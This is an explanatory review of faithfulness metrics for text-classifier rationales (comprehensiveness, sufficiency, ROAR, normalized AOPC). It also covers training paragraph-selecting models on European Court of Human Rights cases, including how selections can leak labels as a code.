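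- **Redundancy:** Suppose either the beating in paragraph 3 or the broken ribs in paragraph 7 is enough to convince the classifier. Dropping paragraph 7 from the rationale hardly affects sufficiency. But comprehensiveness falls quickly, because the complement now contains convincing evidence.
- **Dependence:** Suppose a question can be answered only by combining two sentences. Dropping one of them ruins sufficiency. But comprehensiveness falls slowly, because the dropped sentence is little use to the complement without the other.

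The rationales for film reviews, shorter film-review snippets and Wikipedia comments were mostly redundant. Those for e-SNLI and MultiRC were mostly dependent, which makes sense for MultiRC because its questions are designed to require several sentences. On FEVER, both scores fell quickly. Carton and colleagues interpret this in their text as a sign of irrelevant words, but according to their own table it is a sign of brevity, meaning that most of the marked words are individually useful.

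Court cases probably contain both redundant evidence and evidence that must be combined across paragraphs. For example, five orders extending the same detention are redundant as evidence for a complaint about liberty, but a complaint about slow proceedings may depend on two dates in different paragraphs.

### Agreement and influence can conflict

DeYoung and colleagues' results show that the method that best matches people's marks may not be the one that best identifies what the classifier uses. These are their results for film reviews, with agreement measured by average precision:

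| Method | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

All four rows use the same classifier, so differences in prediction quality can't explain the results. Removing LIME's top words reduces the classifier's confidence the most, even though LIME agrees with people only slightly more than random scores do. Attention agrees with people more than LIME does, and the two methods are almost equal on sufficiency.

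Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, while LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six. LIME led on all three scores for FEVER and e-SNLI, so the scores don't always conflict. They conflicted most on the medical articles, where attention's agreement with people was far above chance but its comprehensiveness was −0.002. The classifier for those articles was poor, with an F1 of 0.429, so it may have made little use of the evidence.

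LIME may lead partly because it relies on altered copies of the text, which resemble the shortened texts used to compute the two scores.

### Texts with pieces missing

A common objection to both scores is that they test the classifier on texts unlike any it saw in training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much this can matter with photographs. Replacing a random 90% of each image with a constant colour cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a classifier trained from scratch on such damaged images reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the images, and the original classifier failed because it hadn't been trained on images damaged in this way.

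Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument needs refining. If a trained model becomes less confident when text is removed, they argue, the removal caused the drop. A model already familiar with such incomplete texts would be a different model. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but on unfamiliar input the prediction may depend instead on chance factors such as the random numbers training started from.

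They tested how much the method of removal matters, using models trained with ten random seeds on two tasks. They removed the same randomly chosen words in five ways, such as deleting them, replacing them with a special mask token, or replacing their vectors with zeros. The same words remained each time, but accuracy differed. On film-review sentences, zero vectors lowered the accuracy of BERT, another pretrained language model, by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Sufficiency scores calculated with zero vectors would therefore partly measure the effect of the removal method.

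Hase and colleagues' solution is to add a shortened copy of every training text, keeping a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. LIME's comprehensiveness fell on all five datasets in their main comparison, for example from 52 to 36 points on BoolQ. They conclude that the unfamiliar texts had made high scores easier to get. The scores may also have fallen because a model trained on texts with missing words learns to make better use of whatever evidence remains.

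*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also trains models on masked text so that they can be tested without retraining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness, so a removal test is valid only if the model was trained on that kind of change. These solutions work only if the specially trained model is also the one in use, so they can't show whether an explanation of an existing, ordinarily trained classifier is faithful.

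Another weakness of the test is that a program can tell shortened texts from intact ones. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a program that detects shortened texts and changes the classifier's confidence only for them. This greatly improved the scores without changing the predictions or rationales for intact texts.

The objection is probably weaker for whole paragraphs than for single words, because deleting scattered words leaves broken sentences, while a judgment without paragraphs 3, 7, 8 and 9 is still readable. The court dataset also includes cases with as few as five paragraphs of facts, so a classifier trained on it is trained on some short documents. But a document containing only the four selected paragraphs has no introduction or account of the arrest, which would be unusual in a real case.

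### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' answer to the problem is a procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an attribution method to rank the parts of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share with an uninformative value.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
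4. Repeat for larger shares, and compare the results with random removal.

Removing the features that a good attribution method ranks highest should lower accuracy more than removing random ones. Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the useless ones highest. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone. On photographs, they found that three popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, were no better than random removal.

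ROAR's main drawback, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a different model from the one that produced the explanations. Suppose the torture classifier relies on the word "hospital". If this word is removed from every training case, a new classifier may learn to rely on "police van" and be just as accurate. "Hospital" would then appear unimportant, although the original classifier depended on it. Hooker and colleagues reply that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed parts were informative to the original model. That seems right, but when accuracy stays the same, the original model may still have relied on the removed parts.

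ROAR also evaluates an attribution method over a whole dataset, so a lawyer can't use it to check whether the rationale for one case is faithful. It takes a lot of compute as well, because Hooker and colleagues trained five classifiers for each combination of method and share of the input removed.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text. Their version removes some of the top-ranked words, retrains the model, and recalculates importance before removing more. Recalculating matters when two words carry the same information, because the second may seem important only after the first is removed. They tested four attribution methods on eight datasets with two types of model and found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, so a method that works on film reviews may not work on court cases.

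A better ROAR score doesn't guarantee that an explanation contains more information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps for images. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons with one type of filter and in 74 of 81 with another. They attribute the improvement to the shape of the removed regions. In one test that removed 90% of each image at random, retrained classifiers were 62% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered but only 5% accurate when they formed a single block.

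If text behaves similarly, this test could favour a model that selects whole paragraphs over one that selects scattered words, even if both identify the reasons for the prediction equally well. Readers can often guess a missing word from its neighbours, and a classifier might too, but removing a whole paragraph removes the neighbours as well.

### Longer selections score better

A rationale that contains the entire document has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because the classifier reads the same text as before. Its comprehensiveness equals the null difference, because removing it leaves no text. Both normalized scores are therefore 1. Selecting everything is an even better strategy here than for F1, which penalizes low precision. The scores mean little unless researchers also report how much text the model selected.

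*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations made of single words with others that link words or longer spans. To keep the comparison fair, it removes the same number of tokens for every type of explanation. A linked pair of spans covers more text than a single word, so removing the top three of each would favour the spans.

But the choice of length can also change which method wins. *ICE* (2026) reports win rates for attribution methods at several rationale lengths, where about 50% is what a random selection would get. These are its results for GPT-2, an older language model, on German text:

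| Share of text selected | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.2% | 54.5% |
| 30% | 57.0% | 49.7% |
| 50% | 66.6% | 42.0% |

The gradient method is ahead at a length of 10% and far behind at 50%. An average over lengths would hide this reversal, so reporting each length separately is more informative. On French text, both methods stay close to 50% at every length.

### Redundant evidence

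A faithful rationale can have low comprehensiveness if the document contains other evidence for the same label. Suppose the torture classifier bases its prediction on the beating in paragraph 3, but would have made the same prediction from the broken ribs in paragraph 7. A rationale that contains only paragraph 3 is faithful, but removing that paragraph barely changes the prediction because the classifier can still use paragraph 7.

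The problem arises because DeYoung and colleagues use comprehensiveness in two ways. They introduce it as a test of whether the rationale includes everything the model needed, but they also interpret a low score as a sign that the rationale did not influence the prediction. In this example, the low score correctly indicates that the rationale left out usable evidence, but it would be wrong to conclude that paragraph 3 had no influence.

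Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use tiny models to show how much the best possible score depends on the model. Each model takes four features and outputs 1 when all are present. The first two features together contribute 0.7, and the other two contribute 0.3. In one model, either feature of a pair is enough for that pair's full contribution. In the other model, both are required. If we remove all the features one by one in the most damaging order, the output falls as follows:

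| Features removed | Drop if either is enough | Drop if both are required |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Two | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Three | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Four | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.925 |

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first model cannot score above 0.600. Models that spread their reliance over many features have a similar disadvantage. Edin and colleagues compare two models that add up weighted features, so each feature's true importance is known. With perfectly correct explanations, the model that relied mainly on one feature scored 0.90 on comprehensiveness, and the one that used all four features more evenly scored 0.75.

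Edin and colleagues found that, for real classifiers on the same dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. They also found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared such scores across models, and argue that those studies' conclusions may be wrong.

Edin and colleagues solve this by finding the lowest and highest scores that any ordering could achieve for a given model and text, and reporting where the actual score lies between them. The empty-document baseline of Carton and colleagues doesn't account for these limits. Both tiny models above output 0 without any features, so they have the same null difference despite their different limits. Checking every ordering takes a lot of computation, since ten paragraphs already have about 3.6 million possible orderings.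 For longer texts, Edin and colleagues therefore use a search that keeps only the most promising orderings at each step.

Language models can also have redundant evidence outside the document. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts both scores to generated text by checking whether a model still produces the same content when it is given only the selected sentences, and when those sentences are removed. Removing them has a limited effect for every method tested, because the model can produce plausible text from what it learned in training. A model that has memorized a well-known judgment might still predict the right articles after every relevant paragraph is removed.

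### Newer work on the two scores

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) asked whether sufficient human rationales are also useful for training. They used six datasets, on topics from hate speech to grammar, and four language models with 110 to 160 million parameters, each trained three times per task. For every text, they calculated how much the predicted probability changed when the model read only the human rationale. They also trained the models to identify the words in the rationale and, separately, to attend to those words while learning the main task.

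Directing attention to the rationales helped on six to eight of 14 task versions, depending on the model. The clearest benefit was for BERT when recognizing arguments on topics absent from its training data, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. But sufficiency didn't reliably predict where rationales would help. The strongest correlation highlighted, for BERT, was −0.49, which was not statistically significant because it was based on only six datasets. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how easily a model could learn to identify the marked words.

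Among individual texts, the tenth with the worst sufficiency scores generally had more correct predictions than the tenth with the best. The difference was 62 percentage points on the task where BERT gained most from the rationales. Kamp and colleagues had expected predictions to be more accurate where the rationale was nearly sufficient on its own. They conclude that the score reflects the influence of the surrounding text more than the quality of the rationale, and suggest renaming it "contextual impact".

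The new name is sensible, but part of this result seems to follow from how they calculated the score. They describe it as using the probability of the correct label, whereas DeYoung and colleagues use the probability of the predicted label. With two labels, the correct label's probability can drop by more than 0.5 only if it was above 0.5 on the full text, which means the classifier's prediction was right. It can rise by more than 0.5 only if the prediction was wrong. The most extreme scores would therefore separate right from wrong predictions even if the rationales were random.

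Other recent work hides text partially instead of removing it completely. If a model gives paragraph 3 an importance of 0.9 and paragraph 9 an importance of 0.5, the standard scores treat them the same once both are selected. *Noiser* (2025) uses "soft" versions of the scores, which hide part of each word's internal representation in proportion to the word's importance. These versions use all the importance values and need no cut-off.

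But soft scores have a similar problem with length, because a method that rates most words as highly important hides much more of the text than one that rates only a few that way. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by comparing methods at the same expected loss of information. Its curves also show whether a method finds a small amount of sufficient evidence or a broad range of relevant evidence, which a single total would not show.

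Faithfulness tests can also give conflicting results. Another common test counts how many words must be removed before the predicted label changes. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), explanations that do best on this test may do worst on sufficiency. This can happen because removing one crucial word can change the label, even though that word alone may not be enough to produce the original prediction.

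Despite these problems, researchers use both scores widely. Namazov and colleagues use the normalized versions on rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* uses the averaged versions to study how removing attention layers from language models affects the faithfulness of explanations. Edin and colleagues' objection applies to this comparison, because removing layers may change how a model combines evidence, and therefore the highest score it can reach, even if the explanations are as faithful as before.

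## Training a classifier to select paragraphs

Chalkidis and colleagues train the extractor and predictor in their court model together, as Lei and colleagues did in the original design. Training mainly rewards correct labels, so the researchers needed other ways to push the extractor towards paragraphs that a lawyer would also choose.

### From ten paragraphs to a prediction

The model builds on LEGAL-BERT-SMALL, a compact version of BERT pretrained on legal texts. It would process the invented torture case like this:

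1. The BERT encoder reads each of the ten paragraphs separately and turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. At this point, the vector for paragraph 7 (the doctor's report) contains nothing from paragraph 3 (the beating).
2. Two further layers compare the ten vectors and adjust each one in light of the others. The vector for paragraph 7 can now reflect the fact that the broken ribs followed an arrest.
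3. Two small networks convert each adjusted vector into two new ones, one for selecting and one for classifying.
4. The extractor uses the selecting vectors to give each paragraph a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 become 1 in the mask, and the rest become 0. If only paragraphs 3, 7, 8 and 9 score above 0.5, the mask is 0010001110.
5. The model multiplies each classifying vector by its digit in the mask, which turns the six rejected paragraphs into rows of zeros. It then keeps the largest value in each position across all ten vectors. This operation, called max-pooling, produces a single vector for the case.
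6. The predictor turns that vector into a separate probability for each of the 40 articles.

Because max-pooling keeps only the largest values, a selected paragraph may contribute little or nothing to the final vector.

The threshold in step 4 makes the extractor hard to train, because training relies on the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each of the network's weights would change its error. If the score for paragraph 9 rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the mask and the error stay the same, so the extractor can't learn whether the score should go up or down. Lei and colleagues solved this with reinforcement learning, which tries out selections and makes the successful ones more likely. Chalkidis and colleagues used a simpler method, which applies the threshold when the model makes a prediction but skips it when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is only approximate, but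 it still indicates whether including paragraph 9 helped.

Earlier models of this type had separate encoders for the extractor and the predictor. Sharing one encoder cut the number of parameters from 82.8 million to 41.9 million and hardly affected classification. Even so, a graphics card with 32 GB of memory could handle only 50 paragraphs of 256 words each. The longest test case has 259 paragraphs, so the model presumably never processes most of it.

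### Four penalties

The loss is the error that training is meant to reduce. If it counts only wrong articles, it does not penalize the extractor for selecting every paragraph. Chalkidis and colleagues tested four additional penalties and adjusted the weight of each on the development cases.

**Sparsity.** The first penalty is the difference between a target share of paragraphs, T, and the share the model selects:

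sparsity loss = |T − share selected|

They set T to 0.3, the average share of paragraphs in the silver rationales. In the torture case, the model selects 0.4 of the paragraphs, so the penalty is 0.10. With a suitable weight, this penalty brought the average selection down from about 90% to 32% without harming classification.

The target is the same for every case, however much relevant evidence the case contains. The Slovak writer's case has 34 fact paragraphs, only one of which is in the silver rationale, but the penalty pushes the model to select about ten.

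**Continuity.** The second penalty counts how often the mask switches between 0 and 1, divided by the number of neighbouring pairs:

continuity loss = switches / (N − 1)

The model's mask, 0010001110, switches between 0 and 1 four times across nine adjacent pairs, so its loss is 4/9. The lawyer's mask, 0011001000, has the same loss. Because paragraphs 7 to 9 form a single block, the model could halve its loss to 2/9 by dropping paragraph 3, the only one that describes the beating.

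The appendix table shows that continuity didn't help on the development cases. A continuity weight of 0.01 lowered mRP from 39.0 to 34.1, and a weight of 0.1 lowered it to 23.9, below the roughly 30 expected from random ranking. The best weight was 0, which is easy to misread as 0.9 in the main text because a footnote number follows it.

**Comprehensiveness.** The third penalty comes from Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. It has the same name as the faithfulness score, but it is part of training. It requires the classification error on the complement to exceed the error on the selection by a margin h:

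comprehensiveness loss = max(0, error on selection − error on complement + h)

Suppose the classifier gives the torture label a probability of 0.84 from the selection and 0.62 from the complement. The errors are the negative logarithms of these probabilities, 0.17 and 0.48, so the gap is about 0.30. If h is 0.5, the loss is 0.20.

A good margin is hard to choose for 40 articles, because the error has no upper limit and some articles are much easier to predict than others. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore tried two alternatives. The first compares probabilities instead of errors. The selection should give a higher probability than the complement for an alleged article, and a lower probability for any other article. The second drops the margin and penalizes similarity between the vectors for the selection and the complement. On the development cases, mRP was 38.4 for the original loss, 32.6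 for the probability version and 41.2 for the vector version.

**Singularity.** A selection can beat its complement and still miss important evidence. The model's selection in the torture case probably would, even without paragraph 4, which describes the handcuffing. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore added a penalty that compares the selection with a random mask of the target size, drawn again for each case in every pass through the training data:

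singularity loss = (1 − cosine similarity of the two masks) × comprehensiveness loss against the random mask

The term in brackets is a weight that makes the comparison count less the more the two masks overlap. If the random mask contains paragraphs 1, 7 and 10, it shares only paragraph 7 with the model's selection. The cosine similarity is 1 / √(4 × 3) = 0.29, so the weight is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. For a random mask of paragraphs 3, 7 and 8, all of which the model selected, the weight is only 0.13.

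The researchers overstate the effect when they suggest that this teaches the model to find masks that perform better than any other. There are more than a million ways to choose eight paragraphs from 25, but training uses only one random mask per case in each pass, and most of those masks are easy to beat. These comparisons can improve the extractor, but they don't guarantee the best selection.

For singularity, the probability version worked best, with an mRP of 42.6, and the vector version worst, with 35.5. This reverses their order for comprehensiveness. The researchers suspect that requiring different vectors from two masks that may overlap is too harsh. That could explain the vector version's poor result, but not why the probability version did badly against the complement.

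The model could also lower the last two penalties by becoming worse at classifying from the complement or the random selection. To prevent this, training adds a penalty for wrong predictions from either one.

### How well the selections matched human marks

Chalkidis and colleagues trained each version five times. The table gives the average and standard deviation across runs. The last row shows results for a model trained directly on the silver rationales, without these penalties.

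| Training | Gold mRP (50 cases) | Gold F1 (50 cases) | Silver mRP (50 cases) | Silver F1 (50 cases) | Silver mRP (all test cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 35.1 ± 1.7 | 30.2 ± 2.2 | 30.2 ± 1.1 | 27.8 ± 1.1 | 30.7 ± 0.7 |
| Sparsity only | 51.9 ± 5.7 | 45.7 ± 5.4 | 43.1 ± 6.5 | 37.3 ± 5.4 | 39.0 ± 3.9 |
| Sparsity + original comprehensiveness | 48.9 ± 6.5 | 44.5 ± 6.8 | 41.0 ± 5.1 | 37.5 ± 6.7 | 39.1 ± 5.6 |
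| Sparsity + vector comprehensiveness | 50.9 ± 3.2 | 45.8 ± 3.3 | 43.0 ± 1.5 | 38.5 ± 1.9 | 42.7 ± 1.8 |
| Sparsity + singularity | 53.6 ± 2.3 | 48.3 ± 1.2 | 45.1 ± 2.1 | 40.9 ± 2.5 | 43.3 ± 2.3 |
| Silver rationales | 51.4 ± 6.7 | 46.8 ± 0.5 | 43.1 ± 5.0 | 39.1 ± 7.1 | not reported |

All the trained models do far better than random selection. In a case with nine gold paragraphs out of 25, an mRP of 53.6 means that about five of the model's top nine paragraphs are gold, compared with about three for a random ranking.

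The differences between the penalties are much less certain. Singularity beats sparsity alone by 1.7 points on the gold rationales, but the results for sparsity alone vary between runs by much more than that. The 4.3-point gap on the full test set is better evidence of an improvement, since it is about twice its standard error, but it is measured only against silver rationales.

The results don't fully support Chalkidis and colleagues' claim that the vector version of comprehensiveness achieves better results than earlier methods. In the 50 cases, its mRP is slightly lower than that of sparsity alone on both gold and silver rationales, and its F1 is only 0.1 and 1.2 points higher. Its advantage is clearer on the full test set, at 3.7 points.

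Singularity may be more useful for making training reliable. In every column, its results varied less between runs than those of sparsity alone, although five runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. Lower variation would matter to someone who can train only one model.

Surprisingly, training on the silver rationales didn't improve agreement with them. One reason may be the researchers' loss, which is the share of paragraphs on which the model's mask differs from the silver one. If the lawyer's marks were the silver rationale in the torture case, the model's mask would be wrong on paragraphs 4, 8 and 9, a loss of 0.30. An empty mask would be wrong on 3, 4 and 7, which is also 0.30. Finding two relevant paragraphs doesn't lower the loss if the model also selects two irrelevant ones.

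#### Do silver and gold rank models alike?

Chalkidis and colleagues claim that the methods rank in the same order whether they are scored against silver or gold rationales. In the 50 cases, this is true for mRP, except for one tie, but for F1 the two lowest-ranked methods swap places.

This is weak evidence, because both columns score the same selections from the same training runs, so a bad run usually lowers both scores. The ranking also changes on the full test set, even though the selections are still scored against silver rationales. Among the four methods tested there, the sparsity-only method drops from second place to last, contrary to the appendix's claim that the ranking holds.

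The results show that both silver and gold rationales can distinguish a trained extractor from random selection, but it is uncertain whether silver rationales can rank two good extractors correctly. A ranking that changes when researchers add more cases is too unstable to show that silver rationales can replace gold ones.

### What the rejected paragraphs still reveal

The researchers also measured how well each model predicted the articles from the full text, from its own selection and from the complement. These are the results on the full test set:

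| Training | Full text (micro-F1) | Selection (micro-F1) | Complement (micro-F1) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 73.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Sparsity only | 73.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 0.063 | 0.181 |
| Sparsity + original comprehensiveness | 72.8 | 68.1 | 59.0 | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| Sparsity + vector comprehensiveness | 72.6 | 69.8 | 59.6 | 0.043 | 0.156 |
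| Sparsity + singularity | 72.8 | 70.5 | 55.9 | 0.040 | 0.204 |
| Silver rationales | 73.1 | 69.2 | 56.7 | 0.053 | 0.191 |

The models selected between 31% and 33% of the paragraphs on average. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness measures differ slightly from those of DeYoung and colleagues because they use the probabilities of the correct articles instead of the predicted articles.

The singularity model scores almost as well on the paragraphs it selects as on the full text, with a micro-F1 of 70.5 compared with 72.8. But it still scores 55.9 on the paragraphs it rejects, far above the 30.8 of a random classifier. The selected paragraphs keep about 95% of the full text's advantage over random guessing, and the rejected ones keep about 60%. Much of the predictive information is therefore in both sets, so the selection is nearly enough for the prediction but often not necessary for it. A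 lawyer can't rely on the selection as a complete list of the facts that support the predicted complaint.

One likely reason is that cases repeat evidence. For example, a case may describe several extensions of the same detention, and the model selects only some of the paragraphs that describe them.

Performance also varies widely between articles, which the overall score does not show. On development cases, the model without masking had an F1 of 85.9 for torture but only 29.2 for the lack of an effective remedy, even though each article had more than 1,600 training cases. For the effective-remedy article, the predicted label is often wrong, apart from any errors in the rationale.

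### Context from unselected paragraphs

The complement may also do well because the model leaks information between paragraphs. The paragraphs exchange information in step 2, but the model applies the mask only in step 5. By then, the vector for paragraph 3 may contain information about the handcuffing in paragraph 4, so the model can reject paragraph 4 and still use that information.

The leak also works in the other direction, so the vectors for rejected paragraphs may contain information about the beating. If the researchers tested each selection by changing the mask at step 5, as their formulas suggest, the leak could have raised both the 70.5 and the 55.9. They acknowledge that some information probably leaks in all their models, but don't measure how much.

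A cleaner test would delete the rejected paragraphs from the document and run the model again from step 1. If its predictions changed much more than before, the original selection was less sufficient than it seemed.

The leak undermines an important advantage of this design, the guarantee that unselected text contributes nothing to the prediction. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes this guarantee as a unique benefit of Lei and colleagues' framework. The guarantee holds if the predictor reads only the selected words, but not if it receives vectors influenced by the whole document.

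Rereading the selected paragraphs without the others would restore the guarantee, but the extractor might then select different ones. *MIL-BERT* (2026), a model for classifying very long texts, offers performance guarantees for extractors that are idempotent, meaning that a second pass over the selected text returns the same selection. An idempotent extractor that received only paragraphs 3, 7, 8 and 9 would select all four again. The court model is not required to be idempotent, and paragraph 9 might look less relevant without the rest of the case.

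### Selections that work as a code

A second leak can occur even if the predictor reads only the selected text. The extractor sees the full document, so it may work out the label itself and signal it through its choice of text. In an example by Yu and colleagues, an extractor selects the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other. The predictor can learn this code and get every label right, even though the selected words don't explain the labels.

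The same could happen with paragraphs. An extractor could select paragraph 1, about the applicant's birth and job, whenever it detects a torture complaint, and paragraph 10 whenever it detects one about property. There are 120 ways to choose three paragraphs from ten, enough to give each of the 40 articles its own code. A sparsity penalty wouldn't prevent this, because a code needs only a few paragraphs.

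Yu and colleagues train a second predictor on the complement, the text the extractor did not select. If the extractor uses a code instead of selecting the real evidence, that evidence stays in the complement and the second predictor does well. Training therefore penalizes the extractor unless the complement is clearly less informative than the selection. The comprehensiveness loss originated with this penalty.

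They tested it on beer reviews. In one version, the extractor first predicts the label from the full text and uses that prediction when selecting words, which makes it easier to develop a code where the choice of words signals the label. With 10% of the words selected, this version reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 82.1% for Lei and colleagues' model, but its precision against human marks was only 68.4%, compared with 86.1%. Adding the second predictor raised precision to 85.7%, while accuracy fell slightly to 86.2%.

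The problem was clearer in reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance. On these, the version that used its predicted label to select text was 87.0% accurate on its selection, but a predictor trained on the unselected text was 85.8% accurate. Including the second predictor in training reduced accuracy on the unselected text to 73.6%. The original selection had left out nearly all the useful evidence, even though its high accuracy made it look like a good explanation.

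The court models don't seem to rely entirely on a code. The paragraphs they select match the lawyer's marks much better than chance, and they predict the articles better than the unselected paragraphs do, even though the unselected text is more than twice as long. But a partial code is harder to rule out. A model could select paragraph 3 because it describes the beating and paragraph 9 because selecting it helps to signal the label.

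#### How a predictor learns meaningless patterns

Liu and colleagues studied how such codes might begin. They trained an extractor to choose a random 10% of each beer review and a predictor to judge the beer's aroma from those words. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate when given the same words, so the words contained little real evidence.

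The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had mostly memorized accidental patterns. The extractor in this experiment wasn't rewarded for signaling the label, so the predictor hadn't learned a deliberate code. But in normal training, the extractor is rewarded when the predictor succeeds. If the predictor happens to associate a full stop with praise, the extractor can increase its reward by selecting full stops from positive reviews, even if full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews.

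Their solution adds an attacker, a second extractor that looks for text that makes the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor associates full stops with positive reviews, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. The predictor then learns to give both labels equal probability when it reads the attacker's selection, so full stops no longer work as a signal.

This improved agreement with human marks by 0.9 to 13.6 points of F1 in all 12 comparisons with Lei and colleagues' model on beer and hotel reviews. Each text experiment used only one random seed, and results in the court study varied by several points between runs, so the individual gains are uncertain, but their consistency is more convincing. All the texts were reviews with two possible labels, so it is unclear how well the method would work with 40 articles.

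The hotel results also show that accuracy is a poor measure of rationale quality. Lei and colleagues' model was 97.5% accurate when judging a hotel's service, but its selections had an F1 of 33.5 against human annotations. With the attacker, F1 was higher, at 47.1, although accuracy was slightly lower, at 97.0%.

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) formally define what it means for a selection to reveal extra information about the label or the input, and derive the conditions for ruling this out. The existing methods they examined don't meet these conditions, but their own method, SUWR, provably does.

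Keeping the classifier fixed can also prevent a code, because the classifier can't learn one from the extractor. Namazov and colleagues used one such method, Masked Rationale Creation, on the court's rulings. For each document, it searches for a short selection that preserves the classifier's prediction when uninformative tokens replace the rest. The original method searched for evidence for the correct label, which is unknown in a new case, so Namazov and colleagues used the predicted label instead. However, a fixed classifier may react unpredictably to documents with most of their text replaced.

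### Training the two parts separately

A pipeline trains the extractor and the predictor separately. The extractor first learns from human rationales which sentences to select, and the predictor then learns to assign labels from the selected text alone. The extractor isn't trained on the predictor's success, so the two can't learn to signal labels through the choice of sentences. If the predictor reads the raw selected text, it also gets no information from the surrounding context.

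Human highlights can still reveal the label. Under e-SNLI's annotation rules, for example, a highlight in the first sentence means the pair can't be neutral. An extractor that learns this pattern can reveal the label by where it selects words, regardless of what the words mean.

DeYoung and colleagues compared pipelines with Lei and colleagues' joint model. These are their results on two datasets:

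| Model | FEVER: label F1 | FEVER: token F1 | BoolQ: label F1 | BoolQ: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, without human rationales | 0.718 | 0.000 | 0.380 | 0.000 |
| Joint, with human rationales | 0.719 | 0.234 | 0.381 | 0.000 |
| Pipeline with small recurrent networks | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.411 | 0.127 |
| Pipeline with two BERT models | 0.877 | 0.812 | 0.544 | 0.134 |

On FEVER, the BERT pipeline does far better than the joint model on both labels and rationales. Part of its lead may come from BERT, because DeYoung and colleagues lacked the computing power to run the joint model with BERT on their larger datasets. But the simpler pipeline, without BERT, also selects much better evidence than the joint model. Human rationales raised the overlap score of the joint model's selections from zero to 0.234 without affecting its labels.

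All the models scored poorly on BoolQ, where the articles are about eleven times as long as the FEVER texts. The joint model, with a label F1 of 0.38, appears to have given nearly every question the same answer. Even the best pipeline found little of the marked evidence, so training the parts separately doesn't solve the problem of searching a long document.

The joint model predicted labels better than the BERT pipeline on some datasets. On film reviews, its F1 was 0.914, compared with 0.860 for the pipeline. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that this may be because the pipeline could select only whole sentences, while the joint model could select any words.

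Another weakness of pipelines is that the predictor, in DeYoung and colleagues' version, is trained on human rationales but receives the extractor's selections on new documents. If the extractor selects paragraph 8 instead of paragraph 4, the predictor's input contains a kind of error that was absent from its training data.

For court cases, a pipeline could learn from the 9,000 silver rationales in the training set. Chalkidis and colleagues trained the extractor and predictor together even when they used silver rationales, so their results don't show whether a pipeline would work better.

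#### Judging each sentence alone

Glockner and colleagues trained a single model without human rationales or a hard mask. Given the claim or question, the model predicts a label from each sentence separately. Training gives more weight to predictions in which the model is more confident, so the model learns to be confident about sentences that lead to the right label. For a new document, the sentence with the most confident prediction becomes the rationale, and its predicted label becomes the document's label.

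On FEVER, this model was 90.1% accurate, about the same as a BERT classifier given the full text (90.2%) and better than the pipeline (87.8%). Its rationale F1 was 79.7%, compared with 88.0% for the pipeline, which was trained on human marks. Training this model on human marks as well raised its F1 to 91.9%.

On film reviews, the version without human marks was 60.6% accurate, compared with 90.1% for ordinary BERT. Reviews often contain both praise and criticism. One negative review praised several actors before concluding that the film failed, so the model had to learn to call the review negative from sentences that were positive on their own. Human marks raised accuracy to 85.8% by showing the model which sentences expressed the overall verdict.

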